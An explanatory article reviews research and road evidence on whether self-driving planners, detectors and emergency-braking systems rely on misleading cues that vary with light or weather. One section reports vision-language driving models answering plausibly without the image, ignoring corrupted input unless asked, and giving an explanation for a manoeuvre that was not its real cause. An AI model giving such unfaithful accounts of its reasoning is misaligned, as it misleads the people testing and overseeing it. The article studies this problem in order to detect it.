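Human judgement is the other stand-in for the right answer. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had people label the validation recordings of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of traffic recordings. Five people watched each 20-second recording and marked every road user that influenced the self-driving car. A road user counted as relevant if any of the five marked it, and the labellers had instructions to include doubtful cases. Even so, only 13% of road users counted as relevant on average.

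Roelofs and colleagues then deleted all the other road users and tested three kinds of network that predict the car's path. They measured the error as the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of six predicted paths. If the deleted road users had no influence on the driver, the predictions should have stayed the same.

The average error of one network, MultiPath++, rose only slightly, from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, because decreases in 43% of scenes offset much of the increase in others. The average absolute change per scene was 0.141 metres, or 37.5% of the original average error. Across all the networks and training variants, this percentage ranged from about 25% to 38%. The error changed very little in most scenes, but it changed by more than a metre in a few, and by as much as 8 metres in some.

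The change in error depends heavily on how many road users are deleted. Deleting all the relevant road users changed the error by an average of 0.145 metres across the networks, and deleting all the irrelevant ones changed it by 0.131 metres. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones, the change fell to 0.051 metres. So the networks responded more to relevant road users than to irrelevant ones, as SparseDrive did.

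Part of the remaining change may have little to do with shortcuts. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that deleting 87% of the road users leaves an unusually empty street, and a network may do badly there because its training data included few like it. They also found that some predictions broke the rules of the road layout after the deletions, which suggests that the networks had used other vehicles to locate the road, even though they also had a detailed map. Randomly deleting stationary road users during training helped. In one network, it reduced the average change from 0.226 to 0.183 metres and also lowered the error on the unedited scenes.

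They broke the results down by the car's speed, the share of road users deleted and the distance to the nearest deleted one, but not by weather or light. They contrasted their approach with tests that change the weather or the location. Their networks also received lists of road users and a map instead of camera images, so none could have reacted to glare or a bright billboard. Any weather-dependent shortcut would have had to come from how weather changes traffic.

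The labels could still help with the billboard question. A tester who knew the time and weather of each recording could compare the effect of irrelevant parked cars by day and at night. Human labels avoid some of the mistakes of a rule based on position, but people disagree. Of the road users labelled relevant, 24% were marked by only one of the five labellers.

### Language models that answer without the image

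Some developers use vision-language models, networks that take images and text and answer in text, to plan a drive or to explain the planner's decisions. If the models' explanations were reliable, a tester could find out why the car braked by asking. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they are reliable with a benchmark called DriveBench, which contains 19,200 frames and 20,498 questions. The study tested 12 models in 17 settings, of which one used clean images, 15 used corrupted images, and one used no images.

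The models did about as well without images as with clean ones. They often produced plausible answers from general knowledge or from hints in the question. Existing test data make such answers more likely to be correct. In the data Xie and colleagues started from, "going straight" was the right answer to about 78.6% of questions about the car's own movement. For DriveBench, they rebalanced the answers and mostly kept questions that GPT-4o, one of the models, could answer correctly. The benchmark is therefore not a neutral sample of driving situations.

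Five of DriveBench's 15 corruptions imitate changes in light or weather (brightness, darkness, fog, snow and rain), so researchers can compare a model's answers to the same question under different conditions. But like DRIVE-C, it leaves every cue in the images, so it cannot show whether a cue's effect changes with the conditions.

The models mentioned corrupted images only when asked about them. An explanation that does not mention glare is therefore poor evidence that the system could see clearly. *CausalVAD* describes a different kind of faulty explanation. When a vehicle cut in ahead of the car, a language-based planner made a safe manoeuvre but attributed it to the low clearance of an overpass, which was not a problem in that scene.

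### Changing the manoeuvre, the speed reading and the simulator

*CausalVAD* also describes a method for retraining VAD to rely less on coincidences, and tests whether it works. The idea behind it is an adjustment from causal inference:

P(Y | do(S)) = Σ_z P(Y | S, z) · P(z).

Y is the decision, S is the content of the scene and z is the context that may have produced a coincidental link between them. The formula takes the relation between S and Y in each context and averages it over all contexts. Since the true contexts are unknown, the method sorts the planner's internal features into 19 typical patterns: 10 for objects, 3 for the road layout and 6 for the movement of other road users. During training, it estimates how much of each feature these patterns predict and subtracts some of the predicted part.

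Adjusting for the wrong context would leave the billboard shortcut in place. Suppose drivers brake in every sunny scene with a billboard, because of a queue, and never in the other scenes. If z is only the light, and half of all scenes are sunny, the formula gives a braking rate of 0.5 with a billboard and 0 without one, so the billboard would still appear to cause braking. The adjustment has to include the queue, which is the real reason drivers brake.

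The retrained planner did better than VAD-tiny, a small version of VAD, in all the main tests.

| Test | VAD-tiny | Retrained planner |
|---|---|---|
| L2 error, driving straight | 0.75 m | 0.55 m |
| L2 error, turning | 1.07 m | 0.69 m |
| L2 error, correct speed reading | 0.74 m | 0.54 m |
| L2 error, speed reading set to zero | 6.94 m | 4.80 m |
| Score in NAVSIM | 80.5 | 87.2 |
| Successful drives in Bench2Drive | 14.18% | 19.42% |

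The results for turning are encouraging, because a planner that had only learned to go straight should do badly on turns. The speed test is less convincing, because setting the speed to zero multiplied the error by about 9.4 in VAD-tiny and 8.9 in the retrained planner, so their relative dependence on speed was almost the same.

The planner was not trained on the simulators NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. In Bench2Drive, the planner controls the car, so an unnecessary stop can affect what happens next. But a new simulator changes the roads, the traffic and the look of the images all at once. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of weather or light, and a better overall score could hide a shortcut that appears only in sunshine.

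### Searching for conditions in which a model fails

All these audits start with something the researchers chose to change. Slice discovery starts from a model's errors and looks for a slice, a subset of the test data with some property in common, in which the model does unusually badly. If e is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct result, the error rate in slice S is

ē(S) = (1/|S|) Σ eᵢ, summed over the examples i in S.

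A useful slice needs a description, such as "partly hidden pedestrians at night", that covers examples the model got right as well as its errors. A slice made up of all the errors would have an error rate of 100% but wouldn't explain why they occurred.

Many methods group images by a network's internal features, and a person must then work out what the images in each group have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) gives the example of a developer who runs such a method on dash-cam photographs to check an object detector for a self-driving car. The developer cannot act on the resulting groups immediately, because a group of bright street scenes, for example, might reflect low sun, wide roads or billboards.

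In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) start with a list, written by safety experts, of the properties that matter in the conditions where the system is supposed to work. CLIP, a network that matches images with text, then labels every object in the test data with these properties. A search algorithm looks for combinations of labels with high error rates, taking into account how many objects share each combination.

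Light and weather are among the factors an audit should check. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) studied how driving conditions affect object detection and found that, among the weather parameters, fog density and the height of the sun had the largest effect. These effects on detection are not evidence of a shortcut.

Automatic labels are sometimes wrong, which makes a weak slice look better than it is. Gannamaneni and colleagues correct for this with

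p(e | S) = [p(e | C) · q + p(e | not C) · (p − 1)] / (p + q − 1).

Here S means that the image really belongs to the slice, and C means that it has the label. The share of labelled images that belong to the slice is p, and the share of unlabelled images that do not belong is q. Suppose a detector misses 30% of pedestrians at night and 10% by day. If p is 0.70 and q is 0.95, it misses 24% of pedestrians in the images labelled "night" and 11% in the others. Putting these figures into the formula gives back the true 30%.

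The simple formula assumes that mistakes in the labels are unrelated to mistakes by the detector. This is doubtful in the dark, where a pedestrian who is hard for the detector to see is probably also hard for CLIP to describe. Some of the same researchers found earlier that CLIP labelled pedestrians in street scenes less accurately than people in portraits, and they attribute this partly to low light. Gannamaneni and colleagues include extra terms for the dependence between the two kinds of mistake, but estimating them takes considerable human effort.

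Like a drop in driving success, a high error rate in low sun would not identify the cause. *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (2023) goes further by applying counterfactual tests to weak slices of a driving dataset, using descriptions of the pedestrians. For a planner, the equivalent would be the two-by-two test with a billboard and two kinds of light.

The search can find the billboard fault only if unnecessary braking counts as an error and the labels include billboards. Without a billboard label, the fault might appear as a slightly higher error rate in "sunny city streets", because most of those scenes don't trigger it.

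### Too few scenes at night and in rain

Such searches need many scenes for every combination of conditions, but recordings at night or in rain are often scarce. Suppose a fleet has recorded 1,000 independent scenes, of which 120 are at night, 200 are rainy and 50 contain a billboard. If these properties are unrelated, only about 6 scenes show a billboard at night, about 10 in rain and about 1 on a rainy night.

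Six night scenes are too few to show that a planner ignores billboards in the dark. If it brakes for 20% of billboards at night, there is a 26% chance that it will brake in none of the six scenes. The tester could then mistake a global shortcut for one that appears only in sunshine. Collecting more sunny drives would hardly help, because the uncertainty in the comparison comes mainly from the night scenes.

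To avoid chance findings, a search may favour larger slices, but it will then also tend to rank rare conditions lower. Merging night with rain would give a larger group but bring back the problems of coarse labels.

In this example, more ordinary driving would add only about 6 night-time billboard scenes per 1,000. Driving past the known billboards again after dark would supply these scenes much faster, on the same roads but with different traffic.

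## Track tests and reports from the road

On a test track, researchers can drive the same car at the same object by day and at night. Such tests have found that the effect of reflective clothing and flashing lights on automatic braking or object detection can depend on the lighting. But most of the faults they found were failures to detect a real pedestrian or car, and lost image information, rather than a shortcut, could explain some of them. Crash reports from public roads are weaker evidence because they rarely show what the same car did at the same place in other light.

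### Reflective clothing at night

Pedestrian automatic emergency braking stops a car when it is about to hit someone and the driver has not reacted. It does much less than a planner but, like a planner, it has to decide from sensor data whether to brake. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested it in three small SUVs for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation. Each car approached a crosswalk at 40 km/h while an adult mannequin crossed.

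All the tests took place in the dark, with 0, 10 or 20 lux of street lighting at the crosswalk. Lux measures the light falling on a surface, and US federal guidance recommends 20 at crosswalks. The mannequin wore black, white, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. Strips in these places help human drivers recognise a walking person.

The Honda CR-V hit the mannequin in 84% of its 55 runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88% of its 59. The Subaru Forester hit it in one of 53. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average speed reduction for each combination of clothing and light. The table shows the results for the Honda and Mazda with low-beam headlights.

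| Car | Street lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The jacket's effect on the Mazda reversed as the light increased. Compared with plain black clothing, the jacket increased the speed reduction by 23 percentage points without street lighting and decreased it by 22 points at 20 lux. A two-by-two test is designed to detect this kind of interaction. But each figure is an average of only four or five runs, and Kidd and Spivey did no significance tests because they had few vehicles and the results varied widely between them.

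The strips are harder to interpret, because a fault present in every kind of light can look specific to one. The Mazda never slowed for the strips. The gap between black clothing and strips grew from 30 points without street lighting to 84 points at 20 lux only because the car reacted more strongly to plain black clothing, so the larger gap doesn't show that the strips do more harm in better light. In the Honda, the strips seem harmless without street lighting because the car did not react to black clothing there either.

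Darkness alone cannot explain why the Mazda did not respond to the strips. At 20 lux it slowed by 84% for the mannequin in black, and the strips only added light by reflecting the headlamps back at the car. This extra light may have caused the camera to shorten its exposure, leaving the rest of the body too dark to recognise. Kidd and Spivey suggest another explanation, that the system may have detected the strips as separate pieces rather than as a human form.

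They also warn that testing organisations' use of mannequins built to a common specification may encourage manufacturers to design systems too narrowly. In IIHS's standard tests, the mannequins wear black shirts and blue trousers. If a manufacturer trained or tuned its system mostly on plainly dressed pedestrians, the system could have learned a rule for recognising people that fails when they wear strips. Pictures from the car's own camera would help to show whether the failure came from such a rule or from a badly exposed image.

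### The same clothing by day and at night

IIHS tested only at night. The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, added daytime tests in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). Its researchers drove four cars at 40 km/h towards a pedestrian target that crossed the road at walking speed. The target wore either ordinary clothing or a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material, like those road workers wear. Each car made five runs in each combination of clothing and light. The table shows how many times each car avoided the target.

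| Car | Day, ordinary clothing | Day, high-visibility clothing | Night, ordinary clothing | Night, high-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The Accord's results resemble an environment-specific fault, because high-visibility clothing made no difference by day but seemed to stop the car from reacting at night. The Accord braked in three of the five night runs with ordinary clothing and in none of the five with high-visibility clothing, but this difference could easily be chance. If clothing had no effect and the car braked in three of its ten night runs, all three would involve the same type of clothing about 17% of the time. The CR-V failed to react to IIHS's reflective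 jacket, which makes a real effect somewhat more likely, although the two cars may use different systems.

High-visibility clothing seemed to help the Malibu avoid the target at night. Averaging across the four cars hides both patterns, since they avoided the target in 60% of night runs with ordinary clothing and 65% with high-visibility clothing.

The Tesla shows the largest interaction between clothing and time of day if we count automatic braking instead of avoided collisions. By day, the car braked in all five runs with high-visibility clothing and in none with ordinary clothing. At night, it braked in all ten runs. A daytime difference of five to none would rarely occur by chance, but this is only one of many comparisons in the data.

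The test procedure may have contributed to the result. The driver released the accelerator as soon as the car gave a warning, and the electric motor then slowed the car. AAA believes this is why the car avoided the target in three of the five daytime runs with ordinary clothing. In the other two, the car didn't brake automatically either, and it hit the target at about 26 km/h, so the motor's braking doesn't fully explain the result.

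### Emergency lights in the dark

Flashing lights can also change how well a detector recognises the car carrying them. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) studied this in *PaniCar* after 16 documented crashes in which Teslas using the Autopilot driver-assistance system hit parked emergency vehicles. They had no access to Tesla's detector, so they ran four open-source detectors on video from a Model 3's front camera and from six other commercial driver-assistance systems.

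A detector gives each object a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a driver-assistance system may ignore objects that score too low. In video from the Tesla camera, the score for a parked Honda Civic stayed above 0.9 with its emergency lights off, but repeatedly fell below 0.4 in three of the detectors with the lights on. In a recording from another camera, the score rose and fell about 1.3 times per second, matching the flash rate the researchers measured with a light sensor.

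They then filmed a grey Ford Fiesta with a phone from five metres away as daylight faded, recording at ten light levels, 15 minutes apart, with emergency lights off and on at each level. The detectors' confidence stayed high in daylight with the lights on and in the dark with the lights off, but became unstable in the dark with the lights on. With the lights on, the lowest confidence from one detector, Faster R-CNN, was 0.95 in the brightest conditions and 0.59 in darkness. The 160,000 lux reported for the brightest recording seems too high, since direct sunlight is usually around 100,000 lux, but this does not affect the comparison between day and dark.

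This is a clean comparison because the car and the camera stayed in place. It covers only one car on one occasion, though, and a score of 0.59 would still pass a detection threshold of 0.5. It also measures only detection, so we do not know whether a driving system would have braked.

Feldman and colleagues attribute the effect to lens flare, in which bright light scatters inside the lens and changes the picture's colours. That would be sensor degradation, and it makes sense that flare matters more against a dark background. But if flare had destroyed the information, retraining the detector could not have recovered it. The researchers added artificial emergency lights to about 27,500 night pictures, retrained three detectors on these and ordinary daytime pictures, and tested the detectors on real videos of emergency vehicles.

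| Detector | Average confidence before retraining | Average confidence after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| SSD | 0.49 | 0.40 |

The improvement in Faster R-CNN suggests that the pictures still contained useful information and that the original detector was poor at using it. It may have been trained on too few pictures of emergency lights at night, which is different from having learned a misleading cue. The improvement may also have little to do with the lights, because the original detectors were trained on general photographs and the retraining used 100,000 driving pictures. A third version, retrained on the same driving pictures without the artificial lights, would show how much of the gain came from the lights. Higher confidence is also not always better, because a detector that became more confident about everything would do well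 on this measure.

The experiment does not establish why the Teslas crashed. Feldman and colleagues had neither the cars' footage nor Tesla's detector, and they note that earlier reports identified distracted drivers as a primary cause. They informed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, which replied that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to emergency flashing lights.

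### Pictures on billboards

Two incidents on public roads look closer to the billboard example. In 2021, a Tesla stopped for a stop sign pictured on a billboard. A Li Auto L9, a Chinese SUV, braked for vehicles shown in an advertisement. Unlike the pedestrian tests, these incidents involve false alarms, because both cars reacted to images that could not affect their path.

The car probably responded to the picture of a stop sign rather than to the billboard itself. If a system mistakes a printed stop sign for a real one, it may then apply a sensible rule about stop signs. The mistake could still come from a shortcut in the detector, which might rely on the sign's colour and shape and give too little weight to its size, height and surroundings. But such a car would presumably not brake for a shampoo billboard, while a planner with the billboard fault would brake for any billboard in sunshine.

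A single stop cannot show whether light played a part. Sunlight might make a printed car look more solid, and floodlights might do the same at night by hiding the billboard's frame. To find out, somebody would have to run a two-by-two test, driving the same car past the billboard by day and at night, with and without the picture.

### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

The largest official investigation of automated driving in poor visibility examines whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) fails to notice hazards. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises. NHTSA opened the investigation on 17 October 2024 after receiving crash reports. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes the suspected defect as a failure to react appropriately when visibility is reduced, and estimates that 2,410,002 vehicles have the system.

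On 18 March 2026, the regulator upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a required step before it can seek a recall. The new opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. It narrows the suspected fault to the part of FSD that should detect when poor visibility has degraded the system and warn the driver. According to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, Tesla introduced this function as it moved from cameras and radar to cameras alone, a change that began in mid-2021.

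NHTSA's investigation is based on nine crashes, one of them fatal, and the agency is examining six more that may be related. Just Auto reports two further crashes with injuries, while Electrek reports one injury. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, NHTSA found that FSD did not detect the reduced visibility or alert drivers until just before impact. In several cases, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

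Tesla told NHTSA that a software update would have affected about a third of the crashes. NHTSA was not convinced that updates would fix any defect, since failures had occurred both before and after them. Tesla also acknowledged that limits in its data may have led it to report too few crashes. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because nearly all of the 55 documents that Land Line found on the investigation page were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. After upgrading the investigation to an engineering analysis, NHTSA asked Tesla for more details about the system's capabilities, design and testing in *Information Request ID EA26002-01*. An engineering analysis can lead to a recall, but NHTSA can also close it without finding a defect.

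NHTSA's description fits sensor degradation that the system failed to detect in time, with no sign that the cars braked for harmless objects.

A learned association could still have contributed to some of the crashes. For example, FSD might have learned to respond to the vehicle ahead only when the picture was bright and clear. Tesla or the regulator could test this by replaying the recorded camera images through FSD. If the vehicle ahead was clearly visible in the images but FSD did not respond to it, lost information would be a poor explanation. If glare hid the vehicle, they could replay a version without the glare to see whether FSD responds when the vehicle is visible.

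The nine crashes are also poor evidence about false braking. The regulator collected them because they happened in reduced visibility, so they include no clear-weather crashes for comparison. Unnecessary braking also often causes no crash. When it does cause one, the car behind usually hits the car that braked, and an investigator may reasonably concentrate on the driver behind.

### Accidents at dawn and dusk

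Accident statistics cover far more cases, but they combine many possible causes. In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) collected 2,100 accidents of vehicles with automated features and about 35,000 accidents of ordinary vehicles. For their main analysis, they took 548 California accidents involving vehicles with highly automated systems and matched each with five accidents of human-driven vehicles at the same or similar locations, controlling for the day of the week and the time of day.

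The model gives an odds ratio for each condition. A ratio above 1 means the condition was more common among accidents of automated vehicles than among the matched accidents of human-driven vehicles, after adjusting for the other factors in the model.

| Condition | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dawn or dusk | 5.25 | 2.55 to 10.79 |
| Turning | 1.99 | 1.42 to 2.78 |
| Rain | 0.34 | 0.20 to 0.58 |

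Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that cameras and other sensors may adapt too slowly to changing light or make errors because of shadows and reflections. They cannot test either explanation with their data.

The analysis compares accidents with other accidents and does not account for the distance driven in each kind of light, so the figure of 5.25 does not mean that automated vehicles are five times as likely to crash at dusk. Suppose that over the same number of miles in each condition, human drivers have 100 accidents in full daylight and 5 at dusk, while automated vehicles have 10 and 2.5. The odds ratio for dusk is (2.5/10) / (5/100), or 5, because the automated vehicles have a tenth as many accidents as human drivers in daylight but half as many at dusk.

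In the unmatched data, by contrast, dawn and dusk account for a smaller share of accidents among vehicles with automated features (3.5%) than among human-driven vehicles (4.9%). This does not refute the matched result, because the unmatched data include simpler driver-assistance systems and are not adjusted for location or time. If the 3.5% also held for the 548 matched cases, only about 19 of them would have happened at dawn or dusk, and a number that small is consistent with the wide confidence interval.

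Matching by time of day makes the result harder to interpret. Two accidents at the same place and hour usually happen in similar light. If their reports list different lighting, the accidents may have happened in different seasons, or the people who filled in the reports may have described similar light differently. The two groups of reports came from different databases, so a difference in how people use the word "dusk" could affect the odds ratio.

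In some of the accidents attributed to automated vehicles, a person was driving the automated vehicle. Of the highly automated vehicles that hit a human-driven one from behind, 72% were in conventional mode. An analysis of learned shortcuts would have to leave out the crashes that happened in this mode.

The same records might contain evidence of unnecessary braking. Abdel-Aty and Ding counted 252 accidents in which a human-driven vehicle hit a highly automated one from behind, and the automated system was driving in 64% of them. Researchers could check how many of these accidents followed sudden braking on a clear road, and whether low sun was more common in those cases. Most of the accidents probably had ordinary causes, such as a driver looking at a phone.

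### One billboard in sun and cloud

A better way to use road records is to compare the same place at the same hour on different days. *Life-threatening motor vehicle crashes in bright sunlight* (Redelmeier and Raza, 2017) does this for human drivers, using records of 11,539 patients admitted to Canada's largest trauma hospital after crashes between 1995 and 2014. It compares the weather at the time of each crash with the weather at the same place and hour one week earlier and one week later.

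This design keeps the road, the hour and the day of the week the same. Comparing each crash with both the week before and the week after also balances out gradual changes, such as the shift from summer to autumn. Bright sunlight was present at 2,487 of the crashes, 2,264 of the control hours a week earlier and 2,254 of those a week later. Redelmeier and Raza estimated that bright sunlight raised the risk of a life-threatening crash by 16%, with a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 24%. Clear skies at night had no significant effect.

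They suspect that bright light makes distant scenery look closer and the car's own speed feel slower, so drivers accelerate. This is a guess, because the data contained no speeds. They took the weather from airport stations and did not know which way the vehicles were heading. Their method is more relevant to the billboard question than their result.

A company with a large fleet could apply the method to a single billboard. It would look for pairs of drives past the billboard at the same hour and on the same weekday, one in sunshine and one under cloud, with no traffic or other hazard ahead in either. The table gives invented results for 200 such pairs.

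| | Braked under cloud | Did not brake under cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Braked in sunshine | 4 | 30 |
| Did not brake in sunshine | 6 | 160 |

Only the 36 pairs with different outcomes matter here. In 30 of them the car braked only in sunshine, and in 6 it braked only under cloud, so the odds ratio is 30/6, or 5. If sunshine made no difference, we would expect about 18 pairs of each kind, with a standard deviation of 3. The observed 30 is four standard deviations above that, so chance is very unlikely to explain the result.

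As in a two-by-two test, the company also needs passes without the billboard, because glare from a wet road or a shadow across the lane could also make the car brake in sunshine. It could use a similar stretch of the same road a little earlier in each drive. Suppose the car braked there only in sunshine in 9 pairs and only under cloud in 6, an odds ratio of 1.5. The odds ratio for sunshine would then be about 3.3 times as large beside the billboard. If we treat the two stretches as independent, this result is only about 1.7 standard errors from no difference. The company would need a little over 250 pairs at the same rates to reach the usual threshold of about 2.0.

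A second stretch of road never exactly matches the first, so if the owner of the billboard takes it down, passes before and after the removal would give a closer comparison. Whether or not the billboard stays up, both passes in a pair should use the same software version, because an update could change how the car drives. The company should also avoid pairing passes from either side of a clock change, which would shift the sun's position at a given clock time by an hour.

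The camera images from these passes would show whether the road and the billboard were clearly visible, which would help rule out glare. One billboard could still have something unusual about it, such as a picture of a car, so the company would have to repeat the comparison at several others.
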